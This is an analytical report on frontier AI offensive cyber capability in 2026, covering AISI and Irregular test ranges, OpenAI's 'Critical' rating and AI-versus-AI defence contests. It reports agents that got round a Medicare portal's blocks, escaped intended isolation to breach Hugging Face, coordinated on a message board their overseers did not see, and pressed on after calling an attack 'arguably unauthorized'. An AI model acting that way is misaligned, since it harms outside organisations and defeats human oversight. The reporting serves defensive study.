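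Larger token budgets don't always make agents more efficient. AISI describes a measure that Irregular proposed, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of the tasks in AISI's comparisons.

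A 30% solve rate also means something different for an attacker than for a developer, because the attacker needs only one success. If attempts are independent, ten of them will produce at least one complete attack about 97% of the time. Agents can fail repeatedly without consequences in The Last Ones because the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

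### A network with no planted route

The Last Ones contains weaknesses that its designers planted, so they knew a route to the end existed. In AISI's next published test, "Zero Energy", the designers tried to make the network secure, so an agent has to find a way through that they didn't know about.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network has three separately administered parts: corporate, management and R&D. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects individual computers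 from attack. AISI gave the agent only its objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the R&D part.

AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

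| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed for The Last Ones. Its fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

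AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used the range. The range was meant to distinguish between strong models for a while, but both Astra models always solve it, so it can now rank them only by time and cost.

The Astra models formed hypotheses about how the hardened services worked, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned across several systems. They also built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges. In early 2025, Singer and colleagues had to supply working tools and a record of the network, because the models kept getting commands wrong and attacking weaknesses that didn't exist. By late 2026, the best models could do much of this themselves.

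Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. All 23 successes are good evidence that the Astra models can take over this network reliably, but because they came from the same network, they are weak evidence about how many others the models could take over.

### What made Zero Energy easier, and what made it harder

The main caveat is that the agents started with too much access. AISI meant them to begin outside the network and first break into the company's outward-facing computers. A misconfigured router in the range let them reach protected internal services straight away, though they still had no login credentials. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", the security term for a test that starts as if an attacker had already got inside.

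The mistake doesn't explain the whole result. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same network with the same mistake and failed every attempt. Real routers also have mistakes in their settings, and a real attacker would use them. But the shortcut let the agents skip the stage of breaking in, which The Last Ones doesn't cover either. In AISI's published range results, the attacker therefore starts inside the network or, in Zero Energy, with much of the way in already open. In the next version, AISI plans to isolate parts of the network from each other more strongly and to test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

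Several other conditions favoured the agents:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alert.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, because they didn't work well inside the simulated machines.
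- The computers were running with security updates from before September 2026.
- The goal was narrow. The agents didn't have to find and remove the research, or stay in the network unnoticed afterwards.

The missing security team matters more than the safeguards for judging the models' ability, because the safeguards only affect who could use the models for such an attack. An agent that worked for 15 hours on a monitored network would give defenders a long time to notice it.

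The network also differed from a typical company's in ways that could help or hinder an attacker. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now use cloud services for at least some of their logins and security. It had no real users, who make mistakes and can be deceived, and no old, half-forgotten systems like the shop's warehouse scanners. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the test network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

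AISI ran the tests with the internet off, so models could not search online for solutions, as they had done in its earlier cyber tests in breach of the rules. AISI regards the results as a minimum because it thinks better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could all have improved them, and because it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. This is reasonable for the models' skill at the task they were given, but less clearly so for attacks on real companies, where a security team could stop an agent that would otherwise have succeeded.

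Haigh took a similar view. He said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves. The NCSC published this assessment, with advice for defenders, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

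### Perfect on the parts, 59% on the whole

Results from test networks alone can't show how much harder a whole attack is than its parts, because nobody publishes a model's success rate on each step attempted separately. In September 2026, Irregular came closer to measuring this by testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both isolated challenges and multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the average success rates.

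| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Isolated: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Isolated: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Evasion means avoiding detection by a target's defences. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 isolated challenges at least once. Since it never failed in the other two areas, both unsolved challenges must have been about evasion.

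Irregular builds the multi-stage scenarios from real incidents. Its staff work out which decisions the attackers faced and what each step depended on, then create a new environment with a similar structure. The scenarios include old and badly configured systems, monitoring tools that respond to the agent's actions, and simulated employees, some more security-conscious than others. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't have seen them in training.

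GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Its average success rate was 59% across all ten scenarios and about 66% across those nine. So in most scenarios the model had the necessary skills but didn't apply them successfully every time. This looks more like unreliability than a fixed inability to link the steps.

The scores don't show whether linking the steps adds difficulty beyond that of the individual steps. Suppose a scenario consists of two network-attack steps, four exploitation steps and one evasion step, all independent and as hard as in the isolated tests. GPT-5.6 Sol would then complete about 24% of its attempts (0.94² × 0.85⁴ × 0.51), and GPT-6 Astra would complete 52%. Irregular measured 27% and 59%. The step counts in this example are invented to fit the scores, so the match shows only that accumulated errors and weak evasion would be enough to explain them.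 Irregular's design also includes an intermediate level of testing, a sequence of steps along a single branch of an attack. Scores at that level would help show where attempts fail.

AISI found a similar gap. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could reliably do nearly all of AISI's longest isolated tasks, but Mythos Preview finished the range The Last Ones in only six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in only three. The range takes an expert longer than any of the isolated tasks, so some of the difference comes from length.

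*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an independent, open set of ranges from June, also found whole attacks unreliable. Leading systems could exploit real weaknesses in websites and make progress through networks like those of a company. But they missed less visible parts of the target, struggled with the long chain of steps after the first break-in, and varied a lot from one attempt to the next. They also left warning signs when defences were active. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, which has improved on most of these points, judging by Irregular's scores, though evasion hardly changed from GPT-5.6 Sol.

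That may help explain why GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on AISI's hardest network but only 59% of the time on Irregular's scenarios. Some of Irregular's environments react to an intruder. Zero Energy had software on its computers to block attacks, but nobody was there to act on an alert, so an agent that was bad at hiding could carry on.

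## How do agents fare against real software and active defenders?

AISI and Irregular built their test networks themselves. Real attackers face software that others have already searched for flaws, and some of their targets have a security team that tries to stop them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the group that Irregular expected to be hardest.

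### Phones, browsers and databases

According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, each of these challenges gives an agent a real system, such as a phone or a database server, and a goal, such as reading a private file. Nobody plants a flaw or tells the agent where to look. As in a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent proves it reached the goal by returning a hidden flag.

Some challenges use an older version of a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to develop an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to get past the system's protections. Others require the agent to find a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about. The total of 86 doesn't separate the two kinds, so it is not a count of new discoveries.

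Nobody knows in advance how hard a real system is to break, so Irregular estimates the difficulty from factors such as how closely others have examined the code and how many protections an attacker must get past.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The estimates are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three groups, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists only seven Elite challenges. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, so a score of zero doesn't rule out a modest success rate.

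The scores also go out of date quickly. A challenge gets easier once someone publishes the flaw, and harder once the maintainers fix it. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the benchmark at the same time.

### Running code without getting out

One of GPT-6 Astra's successes was against a common browser. The model found a flaw in the part that runs programs embedded in web pages and used it to run its own code inside the affected process, one of several that make up the browser.

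For this challenge, Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which limits what such a process can do to the rest of the computer. On an ordinary computer, with the sandbox on, the attacker would have needed a second flaw, reachable from inside that process, to take over the browser completely. An agent can therefore solve the challenge with only part of the exploit chain that a real attack needs.

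Other targets needed only one step. In a widely used database system, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw that let an attacker with network access run commands on the server and read its data. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to also change or delete them. Some models could already link flaws on a real device before GPT-6 Astra's release. In an early FrontierCyber test, a model that Irregular doesn't name combined several new flaws in a phone to reach private information.

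### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding which safeguards a model needs, depending on how dangerous its abilities are. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it confirmed that level, which it had never given to a model before (OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the reasons). A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

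- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a complete attack on hardened targets using a new strategy.

A hardened system has had protections added and unnecessary ways in closed by its makers or owners. The first condition concerns flaws in individual systems, while the second requires the model to plan and link the steps of a whole operation, so a model could meet the first and still be unreliable at the second.

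OpenAI doesn't explicitly say which condition GPT-6 Astra meets. Its summary follows the first, describing a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That wording is weaker than "without human intervention" because it allows occasional help.

The most relevant evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's security experts ran the model against widely used software. The model had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

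In the browser test, GPT-6 Astra had a working exploit chain after 29 hours, and this one escaped the sandbox. The experts then found that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked the model to adapt its attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours.

The other test targeted a hardened operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the computer. Within 12 hours, the model could turn an ordinary user's access into full control, though an attacker would already have to be running programs on the computer. The September announcement describes the attack as combining several flaws, but according to the OpenAI system card, published two days later, the finished exploit used only one of the flaws the model had found. The browser result is therefore the better evidence that GPT-6 Astra can link flaws.

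The automated tests add less evidence. Memory may have inflated the model's perfect score on ExploitBench, since in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published one that it recalled. A newer internal test used software similar to what OpenAI runs to contain its own models, and all but one of the flaws were zero-days. GPT-6 Astra broke through 10 of 22 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol through one.

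### Hardened and "fully hardened"

Irregular was more cautious about the same model. The abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", and OpenAI repeats this finding in its system card.

The two results are compatible because a model can fail in one set of tests and succeed in another that gives it more help. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI allowed web access and dozens of helpers. OpenAI's browser attack took 41 hours in total. In AISI's ranges, larger budgets alone turned failures into complete attacks.

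The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened". OpenAI's experts began with a browser they considered hardened and discovered only after the attack that some protections were missing.

Irregular's result alone might suggest that a well-maintained system could still keep GPT-6 Astra out, but OpenAI's tests show at least two that could not. OpenAI describes its targets as widely deployed, hardened software "including" a browser and a kernel, so there may have been others on which the model failed. Two successes out of an unknown number of targets show that the ability exists, but they are weak evidence for the claim about "many" critical systems.

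If OpenAI judged too early, it erred on the side of caution, because the designation required stronger safeguards and the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it tested them. AISI's later "Zero Energy" result is closer to the second condition, but the agents began with access to internal services and faced no security team.

FrontierCyber has no security team either. Irregular mentions alerts and monitoring only as something it could add later.

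### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, June 2026) reports 20 contests between an AI attacker and an AI defender. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from the security company Alias Robotics. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker started, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

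The contests took place on two simulated networks. One has about 20 computers and represents a technology company. The other has about 15, represents a healthcare provider and a government agency, and belongs to a military training exercise. The table gives the number of computers that the attacker fully controlled in each set of five runs.

| Defender | Company network | Military exercise |
|---|---|---|
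| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 to 8, average 4.6 | 0 in every run |
| alias2-mini | 6 to 12, average 9.8 | 0 in four runs, 2 in one |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten company runs as compromised, but one of them is doubtful. Their rule for a compromise is that the attacker controls either the whole domain (the system that manages a company's accounts and computers) or at least three computers. In the doubtful run, the defender had changed all the account passwords and the attacker got no further than two firewalls. They count all ten military runs as defended or stalemates. In one of these, the attacker took two computers, but the run counts as defended because the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended.

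The military network kept attackers out mainly because its sections are strictly separated. The attackers rarely got past the outer section, even after tens of thousands of password guesses. On the company network, an attacker who controlled one computer could move on to others much more easily.

The defenders' contribution is harder to judge because all 20 runs included a defender. In an earlier study of the same two networks, which Balassone and colleagues cite, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about four hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over the military one. An attack of five and a half hours on the military network would therefore probably have failed even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcome, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating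 the same scans. But the attacker in the earlier study did eventually succeed on the military network.

Preparation mattered more than quick detection. The defender lost the most computers, 12, in the run where it noticed the attacker fastest, after eight minutes. In three company runs, it never noticed the attacker. Changing the preset passwords on security tools helped most. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker used such a password to take over the software that the defenders relied on to manage their computers.

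Some defenders also damaged their own side. One wrote a script to secure the workstations, but the script left behind a readable password, which the attacker found and used. Another caused five problems with overly aggressive security changes, and a third locked itself out. These regressions resemble the ones coding agents cause.

None of the attackers used the usual methods of disguising traffic or covering their tracks, which fits the weak evasion scores in Irregular's tests. A human security team might have caught them sooner than these defenders did. However, Opus 4.6 is older and weaker than the models that later took over AISI's ranges.

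Seven of the study's 11 authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software in which all the agents ran. Another works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied both networks. The paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. Balassone and colleagues conclude that alias2-mini achieved the same strategic results as Opus 4.6, because both lost the company network and held the military one. This flatters alias2-mini, which lost more than twice as many computers as Opus 4.6. The high number of compromises may also suit Alias Robotics because it sells protection against AI attackers, though those results are easier to believe because its own product did badly in some runs.

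### The campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* describes as state-run and "AI-orchestrated". The attackers had connected one of the strongest models of the time to software that fed it tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that the system helped them do reconnaissance, develop exploits, plan movement through networks, and handle data.

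AI did most of the tactical work, but people chose the targets, checked the results and made the key decisions. The checks were necessary because the model sometimes reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist or misdescribed the target's data. Without them, later steps would have relied on false findings, as they did in the failed Terminal-Bench runs.

Irregular warned at the time against relying on models to stay bad at linking the steps of a long attack.

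### Intrusions that nobody ordered

By mid-2026, agents were breaking into outside systems that no person had chosen as targets. In June, OpenAI asked an agent in an internal test to find public information about spending on medicine. The agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and saw unpublished statistics and internal file names (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

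An Australian Medicare portal blocked an OpenAI agent's requests, but the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). Australia's defence minister said the portal held no individual patient records. The government's systems missed the breach. OpenAI noticed it in August and told the government on 10 September.

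The July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, went much further. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and meant to keep them off the internet, but some agents got online and searched other companies' systems for solutions to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

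The agents worked without human direction, dividing up the work and sharing findings on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. One agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. When another hesitated to run code there, a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board. The team didn't know how significant the board was, and by 8 July the agents had built a new one.

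The agents also made mistakes that nobody corrected, though the intrusion still worked. Most already had the answers they needed for their exercises, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they had read that the graders also checked how an answer was found. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Groups of agents also blocked one another's activity.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end" and that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and then to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the breach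 the next day.

### How many weak attempts can make one strong attack

The model behind most of the intrusion was an unreleased one about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed only 27% of attempts at Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. It could do so much more at Hugging Face partly because the agents shared their successes.

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an agent gets through any one of them 1% of the time. A single agent would complete all five about once in ten billion tries, and 300 agents working separately would almost certainly fail too. But if all 300 try the first step and share whatever works, at least one succeeds 95% of the time, and all of them can then start on the second step. Working this way, the group gets through all five steps about 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are less independent because copies of one model tend to fail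 in the same way. Still, the example shows how sharing can make a long attack much more likely to succeed. Defenders can reduce this advantage if they notice the failed attempts and close the route before one succeeds.

OpenAI similarly explains that the message board let agents continue one another's work and pool their computing power. It adds that the agents behind the incident used an unusually large amount of reasoning. An attacker would need as much computing power to repeat it, and a model with reduced safeguards.

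### Where people were involved

| Case | What people asked for | Who chose the target | What people did during the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Help with a real attack | People | Checked results and made key decisions |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Public spending figures | The agent | Nothing that anyone has reported |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Solutions to hacking exercises | The agents | Rebuilt a service at OpenAI without seeing the wider problem |

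The 2026 cases are better evidence that agents can work alone, but they are unusual. Both grew out of tests at an AI company, with no criminal or government behind them. The same is true of the break-ins at three organisations by Anthropic's models during testing, which the company reported in July, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. AI companies keep detailed, searchable records of what their agents do, whereas criminals don't publish theirs. These cases don't show what share of ordinary attacks now runs without people, or how often agents try to get into a system and fail.

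Companies have been late to add incidents even to their own lists. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published on 16 October, reported further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical and took months to discover and disclose them.

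## What do the limits mean for defenders?

An attacker needs only one working route into a system and can discard failed attempts, while a defender has to close every route without breaking the system for its users. Suppose the online shop has 100 possible ways in and its security team closes each one with 99% reliability. If the team's mistakes are independent, it has a 37% chance of closing all 100, the same as an agent's chance of completing 100 steps without an error at 99% reliability per step.

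Missing part of the work is therefore worse for defenders than for attackers. Agents that change large codebases tend to find some of the affected modules and overlook others. A defender's agent that overlooks one module may leave a way in, while an attacker's agent that overlooks half of a network may still get through the other half.

The comparison changes when defenders are monitoring the network. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance c of being caught, in which case the defenders shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens gets in with probability s / (s + c). If s and c are both 30%, that is half the time. If c rises to 60%, it is a third. Without detection, enough attempts would make success almost certain. Real attackers can often come back from another address, so the formula overstates the defenders' chances, but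 it shows how much the attacker's advantage depends on being able to retry without being shut out.

Defenders also start with more information. They have the source code, a plan of the network and permission to test it. An intruder still has to get in and then "avoid or outpace" any security team watching, as AISI pointed out about its Zero Energy results (quoted by Mathur).

### A five-step route for under £150

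*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes how AISI, acting as a defender, spent two weeks searching the cloud platform its researchers use for misconfigurations, meaning settings that leave a system open to attack. The staff worked on a staging copy, which had the same detection systems as the original but no real data or users. They assumed an attacker who had an ordinary researcher's command-line access and wanted extra permissions or other people's data or credentials.

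They tried three methods. A commercial coding agent reviewed the source code, a model worked autonomously inside the copy, and a security researcher steered a model, approving each action before it ran.

The autonomous agent and the steered model both found a flaw in how the platform kept its users apart. Exploiting it took five steps and let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens, though two weeks of work by three teams must have cost far more.

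Having the model read the source code worked less well, although this method made the most use of the defenders' private knowledge. It produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but an experienced engineer found many of them less serious than the model had suggested, or impossible to exploit. Some described trade-offs that AISI had made on purpose. In others, the model had missed a protection elsewhere in the code that made the component safe. The method was the easiest to start but took the most human time, and sorting its reports required the most experienced engineers.

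In this case, permission to test seems to have helped defenders more than the source code did. An intruder with a researcher's access could have found the same five steps for the same price, but AISI's staff could try things for two weeks without anyone locking them out, and they could close the route before somebody used it. This evidence comes from one platform, and its owner judged the results.

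### 407 findings in government code

The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) reports on a larger exercise, a month of weekly hackathons in which nine government organisations used frontier models to scan their public repositories, which attackers can also read. The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The organisations already knew about some of the 407, so the cost per new flaw was higher, and they had other protections in place. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of them.

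Each team built its own tools:

- One put every repository through six AI stages, from triage to summary, in which each stage challenged the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after working out that a backup mechanism already covered it. A person then checked every line.
- Another ran conventional scanning programs, gave the results to a model as leads, and had further agents try to join separate findings into attack paths.
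- Another turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Claude.

The centre says conventional scanners can't trace a vulnerability from one service into another, but the models did. In one critical finding of this kind, a repository behind a key digital service used automation to deploy its code. The automation had safeguards for changes proposed by outsiders, but an outsider's comment could also start it, and the safeguards didn't cover comments. Text from the comment then reached a later stage that ran it as code, which could have let an outsider steal the automation's credentials and tamper with the repository.

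No single stage was obviously wrong. The later one would have been safe if the earlier ones had passed on only trusted text, but nobody had checked this assumption.

The centre concluded that the structure around the model matters more than the choice of model, and that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well. This is a judgement from experience rather than a controlled comparison, but AISI also found that every model it used discovered something worth fixing. The centre says the best findings still relied heavily on human experts to divide up the problem and supply the wider context. It also warns that agents produce candidate findings much faster than people can check them.

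The exercise was meant to find flaws, and each one still had to go through the organisation's usual repair process. By late 2026, two government pilots had helped identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### Writing a patch and installing it

The fullest test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that had to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java programs without human help and on a limited budget. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted new flaws.

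| Result for all teams combined | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |

ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the systems in the final found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's percentages above fit a total of 63, the number of challenges in the final. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 planted flaws, which lowers the shares to 77% found and 61% patched. With either total, the systems patched 80% of the flaws they found. A flaw counts as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a company that bought one system should expect it to find and patch fewer.

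These patches deserve more trust than most benchmark solutions because people checked them. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper about one repair system, the organisers reviewed submitted patches by hand after the competition. A patch could fail this review even if it stopped the demonstration attack and passed the tests.

The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, CyberScoop reported. With so few cases, the difference between the languages may not hold up, but the results suggest that the planted flaws were the easier test. A later review of the competition, *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge," 2026), describes both real technical advances by the teams and limitations that remain unresolved.

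Each success cost about $152 on average, but a success could be a patch, a demonstration that a flaw was real, or an assessment of somebody else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing. Much of the computing money presumably paid for fuzzing, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. An agent can use a crash as a sign that it has found something, then run the same input again to check whether a patch has worked. Repair with such a signal is much closer to rebuilding gotree than to changing a login token. The models behind these results are more than a year old, so today's systems should do better.

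The average patch took 45 minutes to write. But at the time of the final, health care organisations took 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, and other sectors took 60 to 90 days, according to an official of the US health research agency ARPA-H quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Most of that time must go on deciding, testing and installing, so writing a patch in 45 minutes rather than a week makes little difference.

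The shop's one-line patch, which stopped the warehouse from shipping parcels, shows why that is slow. The competition didn't require its systems to find out who relied on the old behaviour. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up. Defenders who copy attackers' use of agents risk breaking their own systems, which attackers don't have to worry about. Chismon says the main obstacle is organisations' politics and constraints, more than the technology.

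The NCSC has therefore drawn up a way to estimate how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the least risky ones first. These are often tasks in which an agent advises a person and changes nothing itself. Agents that can change a company's defences also need limits on what they can do, because AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

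### Noticing an intruder and working out what happened

AISI and the NCSC see three uses for AI in defence: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response (AISI, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*). The evidence is strongest for hardening, weaker for detection and investigation, and weakest for automated response.

In AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one, which scanned the cloud environment and had a small sensor on each computer, detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. For a company with only the basic product, c in the formula at the start of this section may be close to zero. AI defenders aren't reliably better, since they never noticed the attacker in three of the ten contests on a simulated company network.

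Investigating an intrusion is itself an integration task. The gateway's log may show one odd request, the login service's log a normal renewal, and the database's log a large but permitted query. Each entry looks harmless, and the attack is visible only when somebody connects the three. An investigator who misses one computer may leave the intruder a way back in. Hugging Face's AI review of its own breach shows that models can handle the volume of logs, but it doesn't show how often they would miss a link. The government hackathons don't either, because the teams scanned code rather than logs.

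Traffic logs could also make patching safer. Chismon wants research on whether AI can analyse them and prove that an organisation knows every route clients use to connect. The shop's logs would have shown the warehouse scanners, which nobody had documented. The team could then have refused unsigned tokens from the internet immediately, while still accepting them from the warehouse until the contractor replaced the scanners.

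### Flaws that belong to no single component

AI agents now write a large share of new software, and their mistakes in connecting its parts can become security flaws. Suppose the shop's gateway checks every token's signature, so the programs behind it don't. An agent then adds a service for the second country and lets the phone app contact it directly, which is faster. The new service reads tokens correctly, the app works, and each function passes its tests. But nothing checks signatures on that route, so anyone who can write a token can pose as a customer.

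The tests of agents working in parallel showed that agents make this kind of mistake fairly often. A missing security check is worse in one way, because nothing visibly fails. The tests measured whether the software worked, not whether it was secure, so they don't show how common missing security checks are.

The limits directly affected a defender in at least one case, when the defending agent's script left a password in a file the attacker could read. Testing whether the script had secured the workstations would not have found the password. Finding it required checking what else on the network could read the file.

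An AI reviewer may raise such questions, as the chained agents in the government exercise did, but it may also approve mistakes it would have made itself. Human reviewers have limited attention, so it makes sense for them to focus on places where one component starts trusting another, such as a new route into a service, a change to who checks a credential, or outside text that reaches a component able to run it.

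### Making the attacker's chain harder to finish

Even if errors accumulate over an attack, making it longer does little by itself to stop the best agents. At the 98.4% success rate per step that Mythos Preview managed on The Last Ones, adding ten steps to the existing 32 would lower its overall success rate only from 60% to about 51%. If each of the 42 steps also had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acted on, the overall rate would fall to about 6%.

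Extra layers of defense help most when someone is monitoring them, or when one of them is hard to pass, as in Cooling Tower and the strictly separated military network. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* recommends overlapping layers with no single point of failure. In the contests between AI attackers and defenders, the company network's management software was a single point of failure.

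Defenders can also take away the feedback that makes retrying useful, since agents do best when they can tell whether an attempt has worked. In November 2026, the NCSC published an eight-point plan against automated attack tools such as ARTEX, which began as a legitimate security-testing product. The plan includes error messages that reveal nothing useful and limits on how many requests an account can make, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. It also suggests honeytokens, which are fake credentials or files placed where no legitimate user would go. An agent that touches one raises an alarm and wastes part of its budget. Honeytokens should work well against current models, which are still poor at avoiding detection, but nobody has reported how well they work against the strongest.

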